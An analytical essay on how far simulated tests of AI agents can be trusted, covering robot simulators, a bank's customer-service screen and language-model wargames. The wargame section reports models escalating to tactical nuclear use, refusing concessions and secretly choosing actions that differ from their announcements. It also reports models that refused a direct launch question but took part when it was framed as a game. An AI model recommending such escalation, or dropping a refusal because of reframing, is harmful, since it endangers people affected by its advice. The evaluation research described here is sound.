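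The checks catch different faults, so none of them can replace the others. The missile simulator with Red's firing rate lowered to 15 would have passed an output check based on A's campaign, even though it ranked the wrong agent first. A review of the conceptual model could have found the missing stock without any new outcomes, and an output check that included an attack on the depot would also have found it. "Checked against outcomes" is too loose a standard, because one matching result is a weak check if it comes from conditions in which the missing stock makes little difference.

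Sargent adds that high confidence in a model usually requires comparing it with the real system under several sets of conditions. If nobody can observe the real system, high confidence is usually not possible.

The next step is approval for a stated use, which the Pentagon's current instruction requires. This partly answers Davis and Blumenthal's worry, because the approval doesn't declare a model good in general. For the shop with the kettle, an approval might cover comparing how often agents apply the returns policy, to within five percentage points, for customers who write in English. If the shop later wanted to forecast how many customers give up halfway, it would need new evidence and a new approval.

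European law already applies this approach to driverless cars. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, authorities approving fully automated vehicles accept virtual tests as part of the evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulation tools are credible. The manufacturer must explain what the tools can do, how closely they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. United Nations guidelines on testing automated driving take much the same approach.

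The rule suits cars partly because manufacturers can run the same trial in simulation and on a test track. A few hours of braking tests will show whether the simulated car stops where the real one does. Track trials are less useful for checking the simulated drivers of other cars, which may behave unlike anyone on a real road.

### Caban's product of three validities

William Caban, the author of *Measurement Without Validity*, restates the strict view for AI agents. He points to three stages at which a score can go wrong. The tasks may not represent the ability that the evaluators want to measure, the simulated users may not behave like real ones, and the grading may be faulty. He gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and writes

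$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

Here $V_1$ is the validity of the tasks, $V_2$ that of the simulation and $V_3$ that of the grading. In his example, the stages lose 30, 20 and 25 per cent of the valid signal, so

$$V_{\text{total}} \le 0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.42$$

A reader who looked only at the worst stage would think 70 per cent survived. Caban proposes independently validating any test with a total of 0.50 or less before basing a consequential decision on it, and redesigning any test that scores 0.30 or less.

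Caban calls the formula a "heuristic" and says he has not proved it. It assumes that the three stages fail independently, and the result can change a lot if they don't. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and each validity is the share of tasks that a stage leaves undamaged. This is simpler than Caban's own definitions, though close to one way he suggests of estimating $V_1$. If the failures are independent, 700 tasks are undamaged after the first stage, 560 after the second and 420 after the third. If the 300 tasks damaged at the first stage include every task that the simulator or the grading would damage, 700 remain undamaged. If no task is damaged at more than one stage, the stages damage 750 tasks in total, leaving 250.

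The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 25 to 70 per cent, so 42 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Caban argues that his limit holds even when one company's models generate the tasks, play the users and grade the results. He says shared biases only make estimates taken from other tests too high. They may well have that effect, but in the simple count shared failures can also push the true figure above his limit.

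It is also hard to say what the total validity is a share of, because it multiplies three different kinds of measure: the overlap between two distributions of tasks ($V_1$), a correlation between simulated and real results ($V_2$), and graders' agreement beyond chance ($V_3$). It certainly does not convert a simulated score into a real success rate. If the shop's test had a total validity of 0.42, it would not follow that the agent succeeds with 42 per cent of 72 per cent, or about 30 per cent, of real customers.

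A product of numbers below 1 also cannot represent errors that cancel out. If the simulated customers are too patient, which adds ten points to the agent's score, and the scoring program is too strict, which removes ten, the score is right by luck. Fixing only the scoring program raises $V_3$, and therefore the product, but makes the score ten points too high. The same thing happened in the missile simulator when the modellers limited A's interceptors but left Red's missiles unlimited.

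Caban tried the formula on five configurations of well-known tests for agents and could not complete the calculation for any of them. Three of the four tests grade by a fixed rule, much as the kettle example does by comparing databases. Agreement between graders is meaningless when there is only one rule, and a rule can be consistent and still wrong. Caban gives the example of a program that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France, which would accept an answer stating that Paris is not the capital.

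His estimates for the other two stages are also rough. He sets $V_1$ at 0.62 because an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. But his $V_2$ of 0.88 comes from a study of artificial customers on the retail tasks. The product is 0.55, so even with perfect grading the test would only just exceed his threshold of 0.50. For speakers of African American English, $V_2$ falls to 0.80 and the product to just under 0.50. The estimates are too rough to show whether the test meets the threshold.

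The three stages are still a useful list of places to look for problems, since a faithful simulated customer can't fix a test whose tasks reward doing nothing. Evaluators who can get real outcomes don't need to multiply figures for the separate stages. They can give the agent a random sample of real customers, judge the results independently of the scoring program, and compare that success rate with the simulated one. The difference includes the effects of all three stages, whether or not they are independent.

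### When checking is expensive or impossible

The usual objection is cost, but Caban suggests a minimum of only 50 matched tasks, run with both simulated and real users. Many companies could afford that before deploying an agent to thousands of customers. Fifty trials give only a coarse check, though, because chance alone can move a success rate measured on 50 customers by about 13 percentage points either way. A sample of that size can reveal a fall from 72 to 42 per cent, but it can't confirm a lead of seven points.

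Data on outcomes can also come from records collected for another purpose. In 1980 the US Army was planning a National Training Center, where instruments would record the position, movement and fire of whole battalions in mock battles. GAO saw that these records, made to train soldiers, could also help test combat models. The expense of checking a model also looks smaller next to the decision that depends on it. GAO reported that the Pentagon spent about a quarter of a billion dollars a year on quantitative studies, and some of the weapons those studies helped justify cost billions.

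A more serious objection is that some outcomes never happen, or happen too late to be used as a check. Nobody can stage an invasion to check a wargame, for example. Defenders of the strict view reply that modellers can still check parts of the model. When the Army compared Carmonette's predictions with a field test of anti-tank missiles, the comparison showed that computerised terrain gave significantly wrong results for who could see whom. But a simulation can be wrong even when its parts are correct. The missile simulator gives the wrong result although every rate in it is exactly right.

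Another reply is to draw weaker conclusions from the simulator. *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* sets out to list logically sound uses for models that don't match reality. One sound way to use the missile simulator is to argue from a worse case. Suppose the port could survive 200 hits instead of 100. Both agents would pass in the simulator, and both would also pass in reality, because the real Red cannot fire more missiles than the simulated one. Evaluators can reach this conclusion without a real campaign, but they need to know that every important omission from the simulator makes the agent's simulated task harder. If they overlooked a real limit on the agent's own interceptors, the conclusion would no longer follow.

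The strict view is weakest on what should replace the score. GAO's report accepts that governments must decide on NATO's forces, and that the decision involves guesses about when battles end, with or without a model. An official who sets the simulation aside avoids a misleading number but will still rely on judgement that nobody has checked against outcomes either. The view is therefore more convincing as a rule about what evaluators may claim than about what officials may consult.

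Bonder, a combat modeller whom GAO quotes at length, proposed a compromise. He thought decision-makers should not rely on models without experimental support for precise predictions, but could use them to judge the direction of an effect and to choose which data to collect. The missile example shows that relying on such a model even for direction is risky, because the simulator there wrongly ranks A above B.

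## The view that a simulator need only rank agents and screen out bad ones

Developers often need to choose which of several versions of an agent to keep, but they rarely need its exact success rate. If a simulator overstates every version's success rate by 30 points, that doesn't affect the choice, because the ranking stays the same. This is the main argument for the permissive view that a simulator need only rank agents correctly, or at least identify those too poor to deserve a real trial.

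Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argued in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that researchers should judge a robot simulator mainly by how well it predicts which of two methods will do better on a real robot, and only secondarily by its realism. If the simulated scores do not predict real results, researchers cannot use the simulator to choose between agents, even if those agents do well in the real world.

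Simulation can save a lot of time. The real trials in that study took 40.5 hours with a person watching, while the simulated ones took less than a minute. Real trials can also damage equipment. In the tests behind *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), operators stopped testing one agent on drawers after two attempts because it might have damaged the robot. A simulator that flagged such an agent in advance would be useful even if the success rates it produced were wrong.

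### Measures of agreement

Suppose the shop tests four agents in its simulator and then with real customers.

| Agent | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| E | 90% | 60% |
| F | 78% | 50% |
| G | 80% | 48% |
| H | 50% | 20% |

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, $r$. For agents with simulated scores $S_i$ and real scores $R_i$, whose averages are $\bar S$ and $\bar R$, it is

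$$r=\frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Here it is 879/883, or 0.995. The simulator overstates success by 30 points on average, but this doesn't affect $r$ because the formula subtracts the averages first.

A rank correlation depends only on the agents' order. Spearman's version applies the same formula to their positions, first to fourth, and gives 0.8 because F and G have swapped places. Kendall's version compares the agents two at a time. The simulator orders five of the six pairs correctly and one wrongly, so the result is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67.

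Neither rank correlation shows how much a wrong order costs. Robotics researchers therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j]$$

The last factor is 1 for a reversed pair and 0 otherwise. For each agent, the formula takes the largest real gap between it and any agent that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all $N$ agents. The real success rates of F and G differ by two percentage points, so the result is $(0+2+2+0)/4$, or one point, which papers write as 0.01. A shop that picked G over F because the simulator ranked it higher would lose two successes in every hundred customers.

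### Tests on real robots

Kadian and colleagues tested nine agents that steer a small wheeled robot to a given point in a room. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator used for a public competition. Each agent drove five routes per layout, three times each, both on the robot and in the simulator, for a total of 405 runs in each setting.

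With roughly the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. Much of the trouble arose because a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. The agents had learned to cut corners by sliding.

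The researchers switched sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. But they picked that setting from 22 combinations because it gave the highest correlation, and they measured the improvement on the same nine agents in the same room. The new figures therefore probably overstate how well the simulator matches reality, although there is a sound physical reason for the change.

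Finding the best agent was easier than ordering all nine. On the route score, the agent that did best on the robot also came first even in the uncorrected simulator, though only by 0.81 to 0.80. With the correction, it led by 0.70 to 0.64.

Researchers then applied the same approach to robot arms. The 2024 study introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two kinds of arm, and reported strong correlations between simulated and real results. *AutoEval* (2025) later found that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the agent. An agent called Open-π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a simulated sink, but had a high success rate on the real robot. A developer who used SIMPLER as a screen for that task would have rejected a good agent.

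Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build the simulated scenes in *PolaRiS* from short videos of real rooms. They set up six tasks, such as stacking blocks on a tray, at two universities, and ran each agent 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in the simulated copy of each scene. The main text names four agents, but the appendix lists five configurations. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 over the six tasks and was 0.81 for the worst. On Libero, an older simulated test, nearly all the same agents scored between 90 and 95 per cent, although their real performance ranged from poor to very good.

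PolaRiS works this well only if the researchers first train every agent briefly on a mixture that includes simulated examples from other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the agents accurately. The cause seems to be the simulator's appearance more than its physics. One agent performed about 25 per cent worse when it saw simulated images while the real robot moved, but no worse when it saw real images and the movement was simulated. The extra training helps with the images, but it also means that the simulator tests a slightly altered copy of the agent a developer would deploy. Jain and colleagues say that their tests do not entirely replace real ones, partly because current simulators handle soft objects and complicated contact badly.

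The highest correlation comes from *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the physics program with a video model. The model receives the opening camera images of a real trial and generates the next images from each movement the agent chooses. The researchers ran eight agents this way, producing 4,186 videos, and GPT-4o graded each from 0 to 5. They then compared the agents' average grades with their scores in RoboArena, a real-world test shared between laboratories. The Pearson correlation was 0.989. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.970, about what you would get if the two rankings of eight agents differed only by swapping one adjacent pair.

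The grading accounts for part of this agreement. The Pearson correlation was 0.944 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader and 0.901 when GPT-4o's grades counted only complete successes. The full scale works better because it gives an agent partial credit when the video model fails, such as when an object vanishes from the robot's grip. Partial credit is sensible for ranking, but it makes the average grade useless as an estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

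Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to look like spacecraft, mine tunnels and disaster sites, and the Pearson correlation with the real scores fell only slightly, from 0.989 to 0.970. The real scores still came from ordinary RoboArena trials, so the result shows only that new scenery hardly changed the ranking. Jeon and colleagues take it as a sign that the method could test robots before anyone sends them to such places, but the video model may equally have left out whatever makes a spacecraft different, such as floating objects.

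### How much a high correlation proves

Studies like these have many runs but few agents. More runs make each agent's score more precise, but a claim about ranking agents in general also needs more agents. Fisher's method gives a rough margin of error for a correlation based on $n$ agents. It first converts $r$ into

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The chance error in $z$ has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For $r=0.989$ and eight agents, $z$ is 2.60 and the 95 per cent margin is $1.96/\sqrt5$, or 0.88. The limits for $z$ are therefore 1.72 and 3.48, which correspond to correlations of 0.94 and 0.998.

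| Number of agents | 95% interval if $r=0.90$ | 95% interval if $r=0.989$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 0.998 | 0.56 to 0.9998 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.84 to 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.97 to 0.996 |

By this standard, RoboWorld's correlation is high even at the lower limit. A correlation of 0.90 from four or five agents, the number PolaRiS tested, is much weaker evidence. PolaRiS found good agreement on all six tasks, which helps, but it used the same few agents in each. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports correlations over only three agents, for which the method divides by zero and gives no interval. The intervals also assume that the agents are roughly a random sample of those a developer might test, but researchers usually use whichever agents are publicly available.

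A wide spread of ability also makes a high correlation easier to get. Suppose eight agents have real success rates from 10 to 80 per cent in steps of ten, and the simulator's errors, apart from any constant overstatement, are typically about 3.4 points. The correlation will be about 0.989. If the eight agents' real rates instead run from 40 to 47 per cent, errors of the same size reduce the correlation to about 0.56. When two agents' real rates differ by two points, this simulator will put them in the wrong order about one time in three.

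Developers often face this harder case, since a new version tends to be only slightly better or worse than the last. But versions of one agent usually behave alike, so the simulator's errors may be similar for both and largely cancel when the two are compared. A correlation across unrelated agents does not measure how much these errors cancel.

Mixing tasks can also inflate the correlation. Suppose agent A's real success rate is 90 per cent on an easy task and 20 per cent on a hard one, while agent B's rates are 80 and 10. If a simulator swaps the two agents' rates, it ranks the wrong agent first on both tasks, yet the correlation over the four results is 0.96, because it still gives both agents much higher rates on the easy task. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of agent and task. That is good evidence that its video model can tell a likely success from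 a likely failure, but weaker evidence that it can choose between agents on a given task.

The same simulator can also score very differently from one study to the next. On ProWorld's 12 combinations, a video model called Ctrl-World had a correlation of only 0.33. In *BWM* (2026), it reached 0.986 over five versions of one agent that differed in ability, but the comparison was with another simulator, not a real robot. Jain and colleagues, who did use real robots, found that Ctrl-World clearly misranked agents. Developers therefore cannot treat a published correlation as a fixed property of a simulator.

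Other recent correlations are high but call for similar caution. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real trials of picking up objects, but the error bars are wider for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six agents with 90 matched sessions each, and a rank violation of only 0.002. But its simulator received each agent's whole sequence of movements in advance. If those sequences came from the real sessions, as the matching suggests, a developer would have to run the robot first, so the test would save no real trials.

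*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots and other machines, found that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also work on the real machine.

### What a ranking leaves out

Even a perfect ranking does not show whether the best agent is good enough. In the shop's test, E ranks first both in the simulator and with real customers, but it succeeds with 90 per cent of simulated customers and only 60 per cent of real ones. If the shop needs a success rate of 75 per cent, E meets that requirement only in the simulator.

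Several of the robot simulators err in this direction. Both video models in *Persistent Robot World Models* tend to make the tasks easier than they really are. In *PlayWorld* (2026), simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88, but the paper also shows how a video model can invent a success that would not have happened and so distort the predicted rate. ProWorld's results roughly follow the line

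$$\text{simulated rate}=0.82\times\text{real rate}+10.5$$

with both rates in per cent. An agent that really succeeds 10 per cent of the time would score about 19 per cent, nearly double, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would score about 84. The correlation is high all the same, because a straight line with the wrong slope and starting point is still a straight line.

If the line held for new agents, developers could use it to correct the scores. SureSim, a statistical method, combines a few real trials with many simulated ones for this purpose. But that means collecting real outcomes, as the strict view requires. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) takes the permissive view further. Its simulated scores are slightly too high, but it suggests that developers can still select good candidates without any real experiments. That may be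 reasonable for choosing between candidates, but someone still has to find out whether the chosen one works before relying on it.

A good correlation over past agents also doesn't guarantee that the simulator will rank a new kind of agent correctly. In the missile example, if no past agent had attacked the depot, the correlation could have been almost perfect, and the simulator would still have misranked the first agent to do so.

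### Nubank's screen before live tests

Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, uses simulation to decide which customer-service agents to test live, as Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe in *Screen Before You Serve*. Two of the co-authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, Snowglobe.

Language models play customers who write in informal Portuguese about lost or late bank cards. When the agent tries to look up a delivery or reissue a card, Snowglobe intercepts the request and invents a suitable answer, so nothing reaches the bank's real systems. The method therefore cannot test the bank's own software, its delays, or any lasting effect of the agent's actions. The invented answers have to stay consistent within a conversation, so an address should not change between two lookups unless the agent has updated it. Some read-only sources, such as the help articles,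 can remain real.

The developers first run the current agent through the simulator. They then state what a change should improve and set the standard it must meet. Next, they run the changed agent under the same conditions with the same graders. If it meets the standard, they run a live A/B test, which assigns some customers to the new agent and others to the old one. If the simulated difference is small or unclear, they rely on the live test to decide.

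To test how far they could trust the simulator, the researchers took four versions of an agent that had already served customers and compared 1,000 real conversations per version with 250 simulated ones. A language model applied five pass-or-fail checks to every conversation, such as whether the agent had verified the customer's details. The table shows the average share of checks failed.

| Version | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
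|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulator correctly ranks version 4 first and version 2 last, but it reverses versions 1 and 3. The Pearson correlation is 0.74 and Kendall's tau is 0.67. Alcobaça and colleagues call this "high correlation", but with only four versions, Fisher's 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.77 to 0.99, so the correlation is almost no evidence on its own. The gaps between versions are also unreliable. Version 2 was really about three points worse than version 1, but in the simulator it was more than 22 points worse.

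The mistake over versions 1 and 3 would probably have done little harm under Nubank's procedure. The two versions' simulated results differ by less than one point, so the developers would have left the choice to a live test. A simpler simulator, which used the same kinds of background information but lacked Snowglobe's planning, did much worse, ranking version 4, the best of the four, last.

Snowglobe's simulated customers are not very realistic. A typical one wrote 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for a real customer. People who knew the agent well correctly identified 35 of 50 simulated conversations and 42 of 50 real ones. Supporters of the permissive view can point out that the simulator still found the best and worst versions of the agent. But the same language model graded both sets of conversations, so the comparison shows that two sets of grades agree and does not directly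 measure whether customers got their cards.

The live tests measure something closer to that. The developers simulated five versions of a new agent that handles more kinds of card request, and counted how often each version passed a customer to a human unnecessarily. The fifth version did so in 16.0 per cent of conversations, compared with 22.4 per cent for the first. In a live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the bank's older one. A customer satisfaction score, on a scale from −100 to 100, rose by 36.7 points.

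These are large gains, but they do not confirm the simulated ranking. The simulator compared the new agent's fifth version with its first, while the live test compared the new agent with the old one, which handled fewer kinds of request. The first version might have beaten the old agent by just as much.

A second test comes closer to a direct check. The developers ran 29 configurations of freely available language models through more than 16,000 simulated conversations to find a replacement for the agent's current model. They chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which did better than the current model on some checks but failed to retrieve information properly in 35.2 per cent of simulated conversations, against 2.4 per cent for the current model. They reworked its instructions to reduce these failures and then tested it live. The share of sessions completed without a human rose by 8.8 points, and satisfaction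 did not change significantly. The simulator was useful partly because it helped the developers see what to fix. The simulations also revealed that one configuration lacked the software for reading the agent's requests to other systems, but any reasonable simulated customer would have revealed that fault.

Alcobaça and colleagues present the simulator as a step before live testing and base the final decision on results from customers. They do not claim that simulated failure rates match real ones, that the invented answers behave like the bank's systems, or that Qwen was the best of the 29 configurations.

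Live-testing only the agents that pass the screen cannot show how many good agents it rejects. The live test can catch a bad agent that passes, though some customers will be served badly first, but a rejected good agent never reaches customers, so nobody learns of the mistake. Nubank reports live results only for changes that passed, so it could have rejected an agent better than any it tested, as SIMPLER would have done with Open-π0. The bank could estimate how often it rejects good agents by occasionally giving a rejected but harmless agent a small live test. Such a test would be harder to justify for a robot that might break itself, and impossible in a war.

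## The view that simulated conflicts can expose failures but cannot give scores

A success rate is always a share of some group of cases. The shop's 72 per cent is a share of simulated customers, and the shop can check it against the real customers who arrive every day. Nuclear strategists have no similar check. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that there has been no nuclear war between states to observe. Lesser crises have happened, but their weapons, leaders and stakes vary so much that it is hard to say which belong in one group. If an agent avoids war in 80 per cent of simulated crises, people who hold the third view think no one can say which real crises that figure applies to.

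People who hold this view would still run the games, but for another purpose. Panda and Reddie describe a wargame as a way to study how people judge and decide under pressure when there is little real data. They therefore consider the discussion afterwards, in which players explain their decisions, essential. In the opinion piece *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) writes that the good designers she has met treat a game as an expensive research project, and that how a game ends may matter less than what happens during it.

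Panda and Reddie mainly criticize the idea that games between language models show how people would fight, which they call a "category error". They accept that such games produce data about the models, which is what an evaluator testing an agent wants. So their argument doesn't rule out testing agents in wargames, but it implies that evaluators have no real nuclear wars to check the scores against.

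*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 works on AI in wargames, gives another reason to distrust scores, even from a well-run game. It sorts wargames by how much freedom the players have and how much the referee has. In chess, fixed rules limit what players can do and determine every result. In a seminar game, players can propose any action they can describe, and a referee judges what happens. Fixed rules make a game easy to score and to repeat thousands of times. But Matlin and colleagues argue that rules for complicated social situations tend to simplify them so much that nobody can act on the results. They think open games are better for exploring uncertainty and revealing assumptions, which is the use this view recommends.

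### Experiments with language models

The dispute grew out of a few experiments in which language models made decisions in a simulated crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built a wargame and a scoring system for escalation, and tested agents based on five models. According to their policy brief for Stanford HAI, an AI institute, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The worst model was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. These models are long out of date, but the study led later researchers to expect escalation.

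*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in the same game. The study recruited 107 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds, who played in 21 teams as advisers to the US President. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team sets the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has killed members of the militia, and the team decides how to respond to China. The two moves offer 21 possible actions in total. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated 80 games each. In each game, a single model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary advisers.

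GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. "About as often" means that the test found no statistically significant difference, but with only 21 human teams, it could easily have missed a real gap of 20 percentage points. The models escalated more readily than the experts in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second, so the common summary that the models were more aggressive fits only the first move.

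The more useful findings were specific failures. The briefing gave the President's priorities as protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues added these priorities to GPT-3.5's instructions, it ordered fire on Chinese vessels about 17 more times per 100 games. The imaginary advisers also hardly ever disagreed, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. An evaluator can learn from these failures without knowing how often such a crisis leads to war.

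Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran the experiment that attracted the most attention. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but the game gave each action a number, such as 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war.

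At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. The rate is lower when counted by player. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Based on the rates in the table, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 32 of their 42 appearances, or 76 per cent.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
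| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting line, which they did in 6.9 per cent of moves.

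### Rules that produce the result

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both 2024 studies, said in remarks reported by The Decoder that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general known for his aggressive stance on nuclear weapons. She added that her team did not really know why models escalate, though they suspected the training data. Panda and Reddie also suspect it, because the classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than backing down.

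The rules of the game are another possible cause. In Payne's game, the side that escalates more gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Leaving aside some adjustments for particular weapons and threats, the change in A's territory in one turn is

$$\Delta T_A = k\,(a_A - a_B)$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the numbers of the two sides' actions and $k$ is a positive constant. Suppose B carries out a conventional attack with the value 80. If A answers with nuclear posturing, at 175, it gains $95k$. If it uses tactical nuclear weapons, at 450, it gains $370k$. A higher action gains A more territory, or loses it less, whatever B does, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright.

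In the game, nuclear combat destroys forces on both sides, and if both choose all-out war in the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction. But none of the steps that settle a turn accounts for civilian deaths, lost allies or loss of public support. Payne suggests that the models avoided concessions because of their training or because they feared for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a concession has a negative number, so it loses territory to any opponent who does not concede at least as much. The models didn't see the numbers, but they could see the territory change after each turn.

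Some of the escalation came from the game's rules. For nuclear-level actions, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. Payne included this to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game raised a lower choice, so the 14 per cent in the table does not measure how often it chose all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

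The scenario texts also encouraged players to press ahead. Claude, playing a rising power, noted that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Gemini's talk of using its reputation for unpredictability fits the briefing, since the game described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures.

But the rules can't explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself in a scenario about an alliance, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. Payne also had each model play both countries and found that its style persisted. We can therefore learn something about the models from the results, though mainly about how each responds to a game that rewards escalation.

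In a September 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, League and Dawson report that they found a very different pattern when they changed the game. In the first version, AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, through a crisis over a disputed border. The players avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations. The players had set their own aims in both versions. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

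League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times and say that their runs cannot separate the two explanations. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no set goals at first, and they could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu.

| | No set goal | Goal or pressure to win |
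|---|---|---|
| Players propose any move | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
| Players choose from a menu | Neither study | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games |

The top row suggests that a goal can be enough to bring about nuclear use without a menu. An experimenter could fill the empty cell to find out what the menu adds. The evidence from the top row is weak, though. Suppose there were three runs with the instruction and three without it, and three of the six ended in nuclear use. Even if the instruction made no difference, all three would be runs with the instruction one time in 20. The comparison between the rows is even weaker evidence because the scenarios also differed.

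League and Dawson want researchers to calibrate both the AI players and the games by varying the model, its version, its instructions and the rules, and comparing the results with something outside the model. They think AI players should be judged against how people play rather than against perfect play. This is sensible, but people in a wargame are not leaders in a crisis, and League and Dawson themselves say that games bias human players unrealistically towards action. A model calibrated on such games could have the same bias.

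*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses an even simpler game. Only one of two invented countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the other country and wins the game, with no possibility of retaliation. The researchers script nine rounds of rising pressure and let the model decide only in the tenth and last. Because launching is a safe way to win this game, the launch rate cannot be used as a forecast for a world where retaliation is possible. The study tests whether the same model decides differently in different languages, and the lack of retaliation matters less for that comparison because it is the same in every language.

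The framing also affected whether the models would answer. Several of the nine refused when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game. An evaluator who used only one framing would be misled about how the models respond to the other.

A game's starting conditions can also determine its result. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a game that starts with China fully mobilised and committed to war and American forces out of position. China wins every time, so the result only reflects the designers' assumptions.

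Letting players propose any move, instead of choosing from a menu, gives the referee more power. Epstein (2026) measures that power in *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He took 378 actions from nine games in which players followed a script, kept every dice roll the same, and changed only how the referee set the number a player had to reach. When the same language model judged the same actions twice, it reversed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes if it started from a number in the rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent if it set the number by its own judgement.

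A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes moved by only eight. So 24 outcomes must have changed in one direction and 16 in the other. The overall success rate moved by about two percentage points, which does not show most of the disagreement. These changes may not matter to someone who only wants the average, but one of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings. In a game with live players, one changed ruling could also alter every later move. Epstein measures how much the rulings vary and does not claim to know which are right.

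### What a failure proves

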